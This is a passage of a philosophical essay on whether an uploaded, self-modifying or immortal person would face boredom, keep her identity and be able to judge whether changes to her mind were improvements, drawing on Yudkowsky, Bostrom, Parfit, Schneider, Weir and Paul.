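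Other defenders of immortality deny that anyone would reach that state. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) describes a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and may never finish. Some philosophers think that the desires for love and self-improvement can never be exhausted either. Another suggestion is that people could renew their categorical desires by forgetting that they had satisfied them. Every thousand years, the woman could read her favourite novel as if for the first time. This would work, but her life would repeat itself. She would have no complaint while it was happening, though a friend who remembered the earlier readings might pity her.

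Fischer and Vinge could therefore both be right. An unchanging mind might repeat itself and enjoy every repetition. Whether that is a bad way to live depends on whether novelty matters for its own sake, as Yudkowsky claimed when he made boredom a component of human value. Burley concluded in *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) that neither side of the Makropulos debate has firm grounds for its claims. In their recent debate book, *Should You Choose to Live Forever*, Cave and Fischer still disagree about boredom, and Cave adds overpopulation and injustice to the case against living forever.

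### Fun Theory

In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) wanted to show that a mind could go on having new experiences forever. He began by asking whether eternal life would be boring, how the amount of available fun depends on intelligence, and whether a mind that could see and change all its own workings could enjoy itself at all. He thought one good example of inexhaustible fun would be enough to answer the worry about boredom.

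Yudkowsky's example was solving complex new problems. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube faces a deep puzzle with many smaller puzzles inside it. Once she can solve the cube, solving another is merely relaxing. A more intelligent mind gets bored sooner, because it sees at once that a four-dimensional version of the cube is much the same problem, while a human would see a new one. But it can also understand problems that a human cannot. He compared this with the difference between humans and apes. Humans tire of tasks that would occupy an ape for years, but they have far more interesting tasks of their own.

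He claimed that the space of possible fun grows exponentially with intelligence. He reasoned that the number of problems grows exponentially with the length of their descriptions. A mind that can understand any problem described in up to *n* bits can understand 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 problems, and each extra bit roughly doubles that number.

But most of those problems are trivial variations, and a cleverer mind recognizes more of them as such. Suppose a mind at level *n* sorts problems into groups of about 2^(cn) that it treats as the same. It can then enjoy about 2ⁿ / 2^(cn) = 2^((1−c)n) different kinds of problem. That number still grows exponentially if *c* is less than 1. If *c* equals 1, the mind gets better at spotting similarities as fast as new problems appear, and greater intelligence brings no more variety. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not have the mathematics to prove his claim, and relied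 on the experience of the human species so far.

Puzzles alone might not keep anyone going for a million years, so he added emotional involvement. Eating is pleasant at many stages, from the smell of a meal to the last mouthful, and a redesigned mind could likewise feel tension and pleasure at each stage of solving a problem. He recognised that this would be somewhat arbitrary, since the mind would have a passion for puzzles only because someone had installed it. He replied that the human taste for fat is just as arbitrary and also gets repetitive.

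A mind that can edit its emotions could also simply remove its boredom. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an upload called Peer makes himself love carving table legs, and carves many thousands. Yudkowsky returned to Peer in *Complex Novelty*, part of the series of essays he published in 2008 and 2009 to replace the earlier page. He objected that Peer learns nothing from carving his 162,329th table leg, and that a mind which changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time". Peer is a contented tape loop, but not because he lacks capacity, and a larger mind would help him only if he also wanted to use it.

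One reader who commented on *Complex Novelty* thought Yudkowsky had underestimated how interesting table legs could be to someone with a complete theory of them, who might be astonished by the 89,402nd. Another doubted that the universe has enough natural problems for everyone, and could not see why the next irrelevant mathematical puzzle was any better than the next table leg. Yudkowsky's answer has to be that the puzzle teaches something new. But this does not resolve the second reader's doubt if the puzzle's only use is to teach something new to a mind that needs occupying.

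*31 Laws of Fun* (2009), which summed up the series, advised people to grow more intelligent fast enough to make sense of their old experiences, but not so fast that they could not absorb the change. It also compared life to a video game and argued for replacing poor challenges with better ones rather than making every level easier.

The theory presents growth as a way out of the tape loop but does not show that it is the only way. In 2002 Yudkowsky first called his recipe sufficient but not necessary, then a few pages later called it both sufficient and necessary. He argued only that it was sufficient. A person who never became more intelligent might still find enough novelty in other people, who change, have children and make unexpected things.

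### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Bostrom examined a related problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagined a "solved world", in which technology is as advanced as it can be, people have dealt with their political and social troubles, and machines do all the paid work. He argued that much of leisure would lose its point too. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug could keep them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains. Even parents might find that a machine could care for their children better than they could.

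Bostrom separated feeling bored from being in an objectively boring situation. Technology could abolish the feeling, as it did for Peer, without making a life interesting, and he doubted that people could keep up the most profound kind of novelty for long. A baby discovers that there is a world and that things in it still exist when out of sight. No later discovery in an ordinary life is as large, so most adults already manage with smaller ones. This weakens the objection that a very long life would become less interesting than its beginning, since that is true of short lives too. It does not show how small the discoveries can become before they stop being enough.

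Purpose is harder to supply, because it requires something that the person has reason to do. Bostrom suggested that people could adopt artificial purposes, as they do in games. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that dropped it in for her would defeat her aim. Other purposes could come from relationships and traditions. If a woman wants to honour her father by swimming across a lake each summer, she has to swim it herself.

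The philosopher Bernard Suits raised a difficulty for artificial purposes in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He imagined a utopia in which games were all that was left to do, but his hero foresees that many people there would think their lives worthless if they learned that they were only playing. The second reader of *Complex Novelty* similarly objected that learning something the slow way when a faster way exists would not be fun, because there would be no true victory.

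In 2002 Yudkowsky had been willing to remove a person's feeling that her achievements are fake because she could have avoided the effort. But she may be right to feel this way if her purpose requires her to believe something false. A climber who could take the cable car usually thinks her climb is real, but a man who pretends that his neighbour's house is on fire so that he can rescue someone has not achieved anything, however brave he feels. The summer swim and golf require no false belief, and they are enough to give her something to do. But people who want the world to need them would have lost something that no game can replace.

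### Whether life is sweet only because people can lose it

Some people would reject all these schemes because they think nothing can be precious if it never ends. In his comment for the 1998 exchange, Broderick had some sympathy with this view, since hunger improves a meal. But he asked whether freedom requires a class of slaves, and whether healthy people are happy only because somebody might die in agony from cancer. He compared the argument to what prisoners tell themselves when they have no hope of escape. He thought people with endless time would do whatever they wished. Some would waste it. Others might be so frightened by it that they killed themselves, and he thought everyone else should respect that choice, however much they regretted it.

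Broderick's examples are effective against the idea that a good needs its opposite, but less effective against the idea that people use their time well because it is short. Martha Nussbaum argued in 1994 that nobody can explain how intensely people raise a child or love someone without mentioning that they know such opportunities are finite. An immortal who always has time to write a novel later may never start.

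However, even people who never die can miss opportunities that won't come again. A child takes her first steps only once, and a father who puts off watching them will miss them. People free of disease could also still die in accidents. In 2010 the biologist Steven Austad calculated that people who never aged or fell ill would live for 5,775 years on average before an accident killed them. If the danger stayed constant, about a quarter of them would survive for 8,000 years. An upload with copies in several places would be safer, but she might still lose the people and places she cared about.

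Scarcity also has less to do with worth than the argument suggests. A glass of water means more to someone in a desert than to someone beside a lake, because the person at the lake can easily get another. That doesn't make the lake worth less than the glass. Similarly, an extra hour might mean little to an immortal even if her whole life was worth far more than a short one.

Some emotions depend on danger. Yudkowsky did not think anyone would miss the fear of snakes, but he observed that in a perfectly safe world nobody could save the life of someone they loved. He considered letting people keep a little unhappiness so that others could relieve it, but was not sure this was justified. He preferred to give people difficult shared games in which one person could help another win something that mattered to them.

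The woman's father is dead, and this is part of why she treasures the afternoon at the lake. But she would not have wanted him to die so that she could treasure it more. If he had lived another thousand years, she might have thought about that afternoon less often, but they could have gone swimming again.

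## Deliberate self-improvement and the survival of the person

The woman who uploads herself may decide to expand her mind, either to escape Vinge's tape loop or because she wants to. She may then lose her fellow-feeling with the person she used to be, which is the second half of his dilemma. Vinge thought the later being would be everything the original was, and vastly more. If he was right, she would still remember the afternoon at the lake, but that memory would be a very small part of her.

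She could also lose the afternoon altogether if a change deleted the memory or altered the mind that recalls it. Suppose 1,000 memories, intentions and traits link her to the person she was before uploading. If she keeps them all and gains 999,000 new ones, she has lost nothing, but her old self makes up only a thousandth of her mind. If she instead replaces 500 of them and adds nothing more, she has lost half of her old self, but the rest still makes up half of her mind. Philosophers who write about survival usually count the links that remain. Fellow-feeling may depend more on what share of her mind those links make up, so she could keep them all and still come to feel about her human life as adults feel about their first week at school.

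### What a person can change

Self-modifications differ in what they do to psychological connectedness, the number and strength of direct mental links between a person at two times.

| What she alters | Example | What happens to the links |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinking a thousand times faster | None break at once, but she has a thousand years in which to forget for every calendar year |
| Memory | Adding storage, or deleting a bad marriage | Storage protects links and deletion removes them |
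| Intelligence | Enlarging her working memory | Memories stay, but she may drop beliefs and plans that rested on mistakes |
| Emotion | Removing jealousy or grief | The facts stay, but she can no longer relive them as they felt |
| Values | Ceasing to care about fairness | Old intentions lose the reasons behind them |
| Boundary with other minds | Sharing thoughts, or merging | Other people's memories and aims mix with hers |

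Extra storage and speed threaten connectedness least. Changes to emotions and values threaten it more, because one edit can affect hundreds of links. Speed could still harm a person's relationships, since a ten-minute phone call with a brother who thinks a thousand times more slowly would last about a week for her.

It may also be hard to change only one thing about a mind. Yudkowsky argued in "Growing Up is Hard" (2009) that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. If an engineer enlarges one region or strengthens one feeling, the rest of the brain receives signals outside the range it evolved to handle. A woman who gives herself a perfect memory, for example, may no longer be able to forgive anyone, because forgiving had depended on forgetting the details.

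Yudkowsky had been more optimistic in 1998, when he thought that giving more neurons to one mental ability would be an easy way to improve it. But even then, he expected that if he could reprogram his own neurons, he would accidentally cripple himself before getting very far.

In "Changing Emotions" (2009), Yudkowsky considered a man who wants to become a woman in mind as well as body. Yudkowsky assumed that this would require large changes to the brain. The person's old memories would have been made for circuits that had since changed, so she might remember being attracted to someone but be unable to feel what the attraction was like. If engineers rewrote the memories to suit her new brain, she would remember things that never happened. Yudkowsky thought that simply replacing the old circuits would kill the man and put someone else in his place. To avoid this, engineers would have to keep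 the old circuits beside the new ones, so that she could recall her earlier life as it had felt.

People disagree about how much the minds of men and women differ, but the point about recall holds for any deep emotional change, including the removal of grief. Keeping the old circuits complicates self-improvement, because after each change an upload has to maintain the old system as well as the new one.

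### Parfit on what matters in survival

The best-known account of how a person can survive gradual change comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. It answers an objection to the idea that memory makes someone the same person over time. *Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) takes this objection from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He becomes an officer who remembers the flogging and captures an enemy flag, and later a general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory determines identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. Yet the same test implies that he is not the boy, because he has forgotten the flogging.

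Parfit answered by distinguishing connectedness from continuity. He called two stages of a life strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct links between them as nearly all actual people have from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The general is continuous with the boy because the chain runs through the officer, even if hardly any direct links remain between the general and the boy.

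Self-modification can quickly erode a person's direct psychological connections to her original self while preserving continuity. Suppose each revision of the woman's mind keeps 95 per cent of the direct links to her original self that have survived so far. After *n* revisions, the share that remains is 0.95ⁿ, which is 51 per cent after 13 revisions, 49 per cent after 14, about 10 per cent after 45 and about 1 per cent after 90. Because each version is still strongly connected to the one before it, she is fully continuous with the woman who uploaded even after 90 revisions, when almost none of her direct links to that woman remain.

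She can change this result by protecting the links she cares about most. If she protects a fifth of the links and the others fade at the same rate, 59 per cent remain after 14 revisions, and the share never falls below 20 per cent. Parfit thought both relations matter but connectedness matters more. If he was right, the number of revisions matters less than which links they preserve.

Parfit also claimed that identity is not what matters in survival. His argument uses cases in which one person becomes two. Weir (2024) adapts these cases to uploading in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*. Suppose identity consists in continuity. If technicians transfer the woman's mind to one computer, the upload is her. If they transfer it to two computers, the uploads cannot both be her, since they are not the same person as each other, and neither has a better claim to be her, so neither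 is. The technicians would have ended her existence by switching on a second machine in another room.

Parfit found it absurd to dread the second machine, because each upload has everything the single upload would have had. He asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" He concluded that people should care about connectedness and continuity, whether or not these constitute identity.

Parfit was less sure how much people should care about continuity. He thought they could defend either what he called the extreme claim, that continuity gives nobody a special reason to be concerned about their own future, or the moderate claim, that it does.

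### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom (2008) argued in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most present humans to become posthuman. He set aside cost, risk and the effects on society.

Bostrom's evidence for the first claim was that people already want longer health, better minds and richer emotions, and that those who have a lot of them often want more. In one study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8 per cent would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom also speculated that gifted musicians work harder at music than people with no ear for it. He accepted that none of this proves further gains would be good, since even the best-placed judges today are neither perfectly rational nor fully informed.

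Bostrom also compared humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. When a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea, the tribe can reasonably expect so much land to contain something valuable. Bostrom thought the same about the much larger range of lives open to posthumans. He acknowledged that this range would also contain worse lives, so the comparison supports exploring posthuman lives more strongly than adopting one.

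It might be good to be posthuman without being good for anyone to become one. Bostrom illustrated this with an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, and the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs may think Haydn's life better than his own, but turning into Haydn would do him no good if it wiped out his memories, goals, skills and personality. Someone who became posthuman could keep all of these. Bostrom thought the case for survival was strongest under seven conditions:

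- The changes add or strengthen capacities without sacrificing old ones.
- They happen gradually, over a long time.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- She can still use her old capacities from time to time.
- She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires.
- She keeps many of her old relationships.
- The changes fit her life story and how she sees herself.

Some changes meet these conditions much more easily than others. Adding musical ability could meet all seven, while permanently removing grief fails the first. Even if the 90 revisions were gradual and freely chosen, they could leave the woman with hardly any of her old memories.

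Bostrom thought a person could survive without every condition holding completely. He compared becoming posthuman to growing up, in which people lose some of the abilities they had as infants and gain far greater ones. Any standard strict enough to count becoming posthuman as the end of a person would probably count growing up as the end of one too, and nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

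The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that nobody should want to live for 200 years or more, because memories and intentions could not connect a person across so long a life. Bostrom replied that he could easily think of projects that would take him several centuries. Old people often remember their early adulthood well, and better memory would remove the problem. He added that it can be better to live and develop than to die, even if the connections to one's earlier self eventually weaken.

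The comparison with childhood is good evidence that losing connectedness need not be a misfortune. But infants have few plans and almost no past to lose, whereas the woman uploaded her mind to keep a life she already had. She may be glad she grew up and still refuse a change that would leave her as distant from her present self as she now is from her infant self.

Bostrom accepted that a person's commitments might make becoming posthuman bad for them overall, even if it made them healthier and wiser. In his example, Mr Bloggs never wants to go against his wife's deepest wishes, and one of these is that he should not become posthuman. Bostrom considered this a special case, because he thought most people could still keep their commitments and could use their greater abilities to complete their projects better and more reliably.

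This is more convincing for projects than for people. A husband who comes to think far faster and more deeply than his wife can still keep every promise he made to her, but she may lose the conversation she married him for. In Bostrom's own description of the early stages, the improved person stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football and finds new friends with more important interests, and the old friends would be right to think they had lost something.

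People could avoid growing apart by upgrading at the same pace. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky mentioned a future in which all of humanity does this, but he thought it only very slightly plausible because some people would cheat and go ahead.

### Which changes a person could survive

Schneider thought that transhumanists were recommending enhancements without knowing whether people would survive them. An espresso machine is still the same machine after someone switches it off, but not after it melts. People must also have essential properties that they cannot lose without ceasing to exist. If an enhancement removes one, the sharper mind belongs to somebody else, and choosing the enhancement amounts to suicide.

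What counts as essential depends on what a person is. Schneider listed four theories: a person is a soul, a psychological pattern, the matter in a body, or just a bundle of experiences. Most transhumanists hold the pattern theory, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil called "patternism". Schneider objected that it gives clear answers only in extreme cases. Erasing all memories of childhood would destroy the pattern and routine cell repairs would not, but it is unclear whether a person would survive deleting memories of a bad relationship or gaining a new sense such as echolocation. Becoming superintelligent would probably involve many changes of this kind.

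She also argued that having the same pattern is not enough to be the same person. Suppose a machine scans an astronaut's brain, destroys it, and builds an exact replica on another planet. Her argument runs as follows:

1. The machine could have made the replica without destroying the original.
2. In that case, the astronaut would still be on Earth, and the replica would be someone else.
3. Whether the replica is the astronaut cannot depend on whether another body lives or dies.
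4. Therefore, the replica is not the astronaut even when the machine destroys the original.

Parfit rejected the third premise. On his account, a person survives through continuity as long as it does not branch, so survival depends partly on what happens to the original. It is strange for identity to depend on that, and Parfit took this as a reason to stop caring about identity. Someone who agrees with him can accept Schneider's conclusion and still ask whether the astronaut loses anything worth having.

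Schneider then imagined doctors who replace a person's neurons with silicon ones, 1 per cent at a time. The person is clearly the same after the first visit, but after the last the brain consists of entirely new matter, like the replica's. No particular percentage could mark the point at which one person ends and another begins, so she concluded that something is deeply wrong with patternism. That conclusion follows only if there must always be a definite answer to whether the original person still exists. A defender of patternism can say that there is no definite answer in the middle of the process, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, even though some men clearly are.

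Mark Walker approached the problem through consent in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (2008). He described two experiments that he thought scientists could already attempt: grafting fetal neurons into the brain of a healthy adult, and altering the genes that control an embryo's brain growth. The first seems less troubling because an adult can consent to the risk.

An argument from Aristotle casts doubt on this difference. He thought that a man who wishes his friend well cannot wish him to become a god, because the friend would no longer exist to benefit. If becoming posthuman likewise ends the person's existence, the adult volunteer has agreed only to die and to have his body used to make somebody new. The new person, like the child who grows from the embryo, has not agreed to any of this. A right to change oneself covers only changes that one survives, and Walker remarked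 that nobody can claim a right to become a bacterium.

If Aristotle meant that people must remain members of their species, Walker thought the claim doubtful. He imagined having a flesh-eating disease and receiving artificial parts until none of his original body was left. Everyone who knew him would still recognise him, although he would no longer be a biological human. Walker suggested that the problem may come from imagining that the friend becomes a god instantly, in which case people could become posthuman slowly. But he doubted that they would need to. He described an imaginary species whose babies become adults overnight, already speaking the language and knowing the culture, and asked whether their parents would be wrong to think them the same individuals. He also suggested that people already decide in part who they will be when they choose their friends and education.

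Walker presented these as hints, not a theory. They make it doubtful that survival requires human biology or gradual change, but do not establish what it does require. His overnight adults have also lived for only two days. A woman of forty who woke up with a new character and only faint memories of her family would find it much harder to convince anyone, including herself, that she had lost nothing.

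### A dilemma about wanting to survive

Weir argues that the usual case for becoming posthuman rests on two incompatible ideas of what a person is. The argument has five premises:

1. People want to become posthuman so that they themselves can escape death and enjoy a better life.
2. This makes sense only if a person's own future existence matters a great deal.
3. It matters a great deal only if identity is a further fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, as it would be if people had indivisible souls.
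4. People expect to survive uploading only because they think identity is nothing more than such continuity.
5. Identity cannot be both.

If all five are true, the reason for wanting the change contradicts the reason for thinking that anyone could survive it.

The first premise describes many transhumanists well. Weir cites Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", which is signed by the reader's possible future self. Weir also finds the fourth premise in the movement's literature, including its official FAQ, which describes survival as the conservation of "certain information patterns". The fifth is true by definition. This leaves the second and third, which come from Parfit's claim that identity does not matter if it consists only in continuity.

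Weir supports that claim with borderline cases as well as double uploads. Suppose surgeons replace half of the woman's brain with silicon. If survival is a matter of degree, there may be no definite answer to whether the patient who wakes up is her, just as there may be none to whether England was the same nation after 1066. People would have to draw a line somewhere, and nothing important could depend on where they drew it. But even if the line is arbitrary, the differences it is meant to track can matter. The age of adulthood is partly arbitrary, for example, yet it matters how mature people are. Similarly, the woman can care how much of her mind survives without caring which side of the line she falls on.

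The philosopher Ernest Sosa defended the importance of identity with an analogy. He imagined someone who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces. He argued that this person should start valuing such solids rather than stop loving cubes. Similarly, people who learn that survival is non-branching continuity should value non-branching continuity. Weir answers with the example of amethyst, which people once valued because they believed it prevented drunkenness. Someone who learns that it is ordinary violet quartz can reasonably value it less.

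The better comparison depends on why the woman wanted to survive. If she hoped that an indivisible soul would go on existing, learning that she has none is like learning that amethyst has no magic. If she wanted someone to remember her father from the inside and to finish what she had started, continuity and connectedness can give her that even without a soul. Most people have never separated these hopes, so Weir's second and third premises are probably true of only some people.

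The philosopher Mark Johnston held that identity usually matters, but that in a bizarre case it is reasonable to extend the same concern to both copies. Weir points out that transhumanists recommend exactly such cases. David Lewis suggested that two people had shared one body all along, and that both survive the double upload. On this view, if someone later destroys the second computer, one of the two people dies, although a mind continuous with hers is still running on the first. Lewis conceded Parfit's conclusion that the only rational wish in such a case is for someone continuous with oneself to exist.

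Others might accept that identity is a further fact and still argue that people survive uploading. Chalmers imagined replacing a brain with silicon 1 per cent at a time, much as Schneider had, but reasoned in the opposite direction. He argued that people survive the first step, since otherwise the everyday death of neurons might be killing them. Each later step is much the same, so they survive the whole process. They should also survive if it happens quickly, or all at once.

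Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100 per cent. Unlike Lego, the silicon would do the work of the neurons, but this difference matters only if doing the same work preserves identity, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Chalmers also expected that most people would come to accept gradual uploading, because they would not believe that the process was killing their friends and families. Schneider and Joseph Corabi objected that families would react the same way to a replica. Greater minds might not settle the matter either. If identity depends on where souls go, Weir sees no reason to think more computing power would help anyone track them.

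Finally, people could follow Parfit and seek enhancement for the sake of continuity, whether or not they survive. Weir objects that many people, including himself, would have little interest in a digital replica who was not really them. He would rather live on through children and philosophy articles. His second objection is that people who do value continuity should choose enhancements that change them as little as possible.

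The second objection supports caution but goes too far, because people who value connectedness can also value other things. Suppose a mild enhancement keeps 90 per cent of the woman's links, and a radical one keeps 40 per cent but makes her life three times as good. If she multiplies the percentage of links kept by how good her life would be, the mild enhancement scores 90 and the radical one scores 120. A woman who cared more about her past would give the links more weight and might choose the mild enhancement. If her only alternative is death, which keeps no links, even the radical enhancement preserves more than refusing it would.

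### A process, a slow change or an archive

Chislenko called the loss that Vinge feared "death forward", in which a person disappears by developing into something else. He advised people to think of themselves as processes. A fire burns all evening although no single flame lasts, and people who think of themselves this way need not mourn each version of themselves as it passes.

On this view, she keeps the chain of continuity, and whoever is at the end of it benefits. The advice could make her less afraid, but it does not protect the afternoon at the lake. It also applies too widely. Her family is a process that began long before she was born, and she does not expect to survive as her great-grandchildren. Chislenko needs to appeal to memories and intentions to explain why the growing upload is her process and her great-grandchildren are not, but growth may remove those links.

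Gradual change is more practical because a person can test each alteration, reverse it if it goes wrong, and give the people who love her time to adjust. Each version keeps most of what mattered to the version before. But slowness alone does not preserve the original. If each of 14 revisions removes 5 per cent of the remaining links to the original, 49 per cent are left whether the revisions take two weeks or two thousand years. Walker imagined changes so small that friends would not notice them from one day to the next, but people can lose something without noticing, as when someone finds an old diary and cannot remember the person who wrote it.

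In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky described a third possibility, which he called the Archive. He thought nothing of the old personality would survive beyond a certain level of intelligence. But if computing power and memory were unlimited, earlier selves, from the original human up to the most intelligent version with a recognisable personality, might keep running alongside their altered descendants. Millions of versions might change themselves in strange ways, while the one who had lived through the Singularity would always exist as a backup. He thought the Archive was unlikely, but that it would probably be the most enjoyable outcome for humans.

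The Archive keeps more than the other two proposals do, because someone still remembers the lake as it was and goes on living as the original woman. A stored file that nobody ran would be a much poorer substitute, since it would hold the record of her life without anyone to recall it. But the archived woman does not grow, and the version of her who does may still lose her old life. Before the split, she can look forward to both futures if Parfit was right about double success, but afterwards each woman has only one. The archived woman may remember deciding to become a superintelligence and be disappointed to find herself still human.

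If she is free to try again, and every version of her leaves one copy behind and grows, the number of versions doubles each round and exceeds a billion after 30 rounds. Yudkowsky's condition of unlimited computing power is therefore essential. With limited resources, someone would have to decide which versions to stop, and each would be a person who wanted to go on living.

Copies also complicate commitments. If a married woman were copied, both women would remember marrying the same man, and both would have made him the same promises. They could share memories without conflict, since one can recall her father without taking anything from the other, but sharing a husband would be harder. He may not want two wives or be able to choose between them.

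They might solve this by merging again. Parfit thought that when two people fuse, compatible traits could both survive, while conflicting ones would weaken or cancel out. The woman could lose much of her character by merging with a stranger, but merging with a recent copy might even restore some of her lost links to the original. If each copy has independently lost 5 per cent of those links, and the merged mind keeps every link that either one still has, it lacks only the 0.25 per cent (0.05²) that both have lost, so 99.75 per cent survive. The longer the copies live apart, though, the more their characters will conflict. They would also have to work out how one woman can remember spending the same evening in two places.

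### What people think is essential to a self

In five experiments reported in "The Essential Moral Self" (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked ordinary people how much changes to different parts of the mind would make someone a different person. The changes were hypothetical, caused by such things as a brain injury or a pill that altered a single trait. Participants judged that moral traits mattered most, memory less and perception least. Among memories, emotional and autobiographical ones mattered more than other kinds.

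Strohminger and Nichols found a similar pattern in real illness the following year. They questioned 248 relatives and friends of patients with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that mainly affects movement. Patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, seemed least like themselves. Changes in moral traits predicted these judgements much better than memory loss did.

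Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues showed in 2018 that children between eight and ten, like adults, thought people would change more if they gave up a widely shared moral belief, such as that hitting is wrong, than if they changed their minds about a controversial one. The researchers suggested that people link moral change with lost friendships, and lost friendships with a changed identity. If so, the judgements may be partly about whether someone would still be a good friend.

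In four studies for a 2008 paper on enhancement drugs for healthy people, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young adults which traits they would take a drug to improve. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. The difference disappeared when an advertisement presented the drug as enabling people to be who they really were instead of making them more than who they were.

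These results need not conflict with the idea that people would want above all to keep their memories. A drug that improves memory leaves existing memories alone, so the young adults were not being asked to give up their past. Similarly, someone may think that a father who has turned cruel is a different person and still treasure memories of what they did together when he was kind.

The way people use the phrase "a different person" also makes it hard to draw conclusions about survival. Kevin Tobia found in 2015 that people were more likely to deny that a man was the same person after an injury if it made him cruel than if it made him kind, although his character changed equally in both cases. It is hard to see how a man could cease to exist by getting worse if he would survive an equally large improvement. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that people in such experiments are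 usually judging how similar someone is to their former self. For example, a prisoner who says he is a different person now is not claiming that someone else committed the crime.

Even clear and stable judgements about survival would not show who wakes up after an upload. If people have souls, surveying opinions would not reveal where the soul went. If people consist only of continuity and connectedness, engineers could know how much of each remains, and there would be no further fact to discover. The experiments are more useful as evidence of what people care about. The woman's friends might more easily forgive her for forgetting their names than for losing her kindness, while she might care most about a memory of her father that none of them shares.

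## Who can judge that a changed mind is better

A person can survive a change to her mind and still be worse off for it. Suppose the woman who uploaded herself removes her capacity to grieve, and the person who wakes up is still her. Before the change, she thought mourning her father was part of loving him. Afterwards, she thinks of her grief as a long illness she has recovered from. She needs a way to decide which opinion to trust, but she can only judge with the mind she has at the time.

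A person might refuse to have her grief removed and, once it was gone, refuse to have it back. Neither refusal need be irrational. Nebel (2015) explains in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that economists allow preferences to depend on a person's starting point. She can therefore consistently prefer life with grief while she has it and life without grief once it is gone. She would contradict herself if she preferred each life to the other at the same moment.

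### Approval that comes with the change

People who have changed know what the change is like, but their approval isn't enough to show that they are better off, because the change itself may have caused it. Suppose an engineer sells a modification that makes people slower and more gullible, and adds an edit that makes every customer delighted with the result. All of them would recommend the modification, but only because of that edit.

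Later approval is weaker evidence that a modification was good if people would also have approved of a bad one. Suppose the woman thinks a modification has a 30 per cent chance of being good for her. If 90 per cent of people approve after a good modification and 30 per cent after a bad one, hearing that an earlier user approves raises the chance to 56 per cent, since (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.56. If the modification makes everyone approve of it, whether it is good or bad, the chance stays at 30 per cent however many users she asks.

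Removing grief makes the evidence unreliable, much as fraud does, though it involves none. The woman could miss her grief only by feeling its loss, and the change removes much of her ability to feel losses.

People also change their own preferences without engineering. Nebel discusses an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, in which Erin spends years trying to become a great dancer and fails. She takes up painting and, to spare herself frustration, trains herself to prefer it. Dorsey thinks her new preference does not help determine what is good for her. Nebel thinks it might, but he distinguishes the benefits of having a preference from reasons to think that the thing preferred is good. An upload who makes herself content with her life does benefit, because contentment is pleasant, but her contentment is not evidence that her life is good.

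Later approval can mislead even when it is sincere and reasonable. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) considered parents who expect to be glad they left their baby's deafness untreated, because they will love the person the child becomes. Their gladness would make sense, but Harman thought it a poor reason for withholding the treatment. Similarly, the woman without grief may have friends and work she would never have found while mourning. She can be glad of them even if her life would have been better with grief.

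### Refusing what one has never experienced

Refusal beforehand has the opposite weakness. A boy of eight may declare that he never wants to fall in love, and nobody treats his opinion as informed. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that adults face some choices in much the same position. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, as tasting a new fruit does. It is personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. When an experience is both, Paul's argument runs as follows:

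1. People usually make major personal choices by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and comparing the results.
2. They cannot imagine a transformative outcome well enough to say how good it would be.
3. The experience may also change the preferences they would use to judge it.
4. Therefore, they cannot make such a choice rationally in the usual way.

In Paul's best-known example, a person can choose to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and tell her they love it. She cannot know what being a vampire is like, and she has reason to suspect that the change itself makes people love it.

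The woman is better placed to judge the loss of her grief, since she knows how grief feels. But she has never remembered the funeral as someone who cannot grieve, so she is partly guessing what that would be like. She would be guessing far more about a new sense or an emotion that no human has had.

Paul suggested that people could choose by asking whether they want to discover who they would become. This gives a boy a reason to grow up, but it gives too much encouragement to someone who wonders what it would be like to enjoy cruelty, unless she also consults her current values.

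The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should give weight to the values of both their present and future selves. Suppose the woman's present self rates life with grief at 8 out of 10 and life without it at 3. Her later self will rate her life at 8 if she keeps her grief and at 9 if she removes it. If her present self's ratings get a weight of *w* and her later self's get 1 − *w*, removing the grief scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*, and keeping it scores 8. Removing it scores higher only if *w* is less than one sixth.

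She still has to choose the weights, and the two selves may not use the same scale. If ratings have no upper limit, the engineer could also exploit the method by making the later self delighted enough for any modification to win. The weights therefore have to depend partly on how the later self came to hold her opinions.

### The young Russian

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who distrusts his future opinions. He expects to inherit vast estates in several years and, as a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as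 gone.

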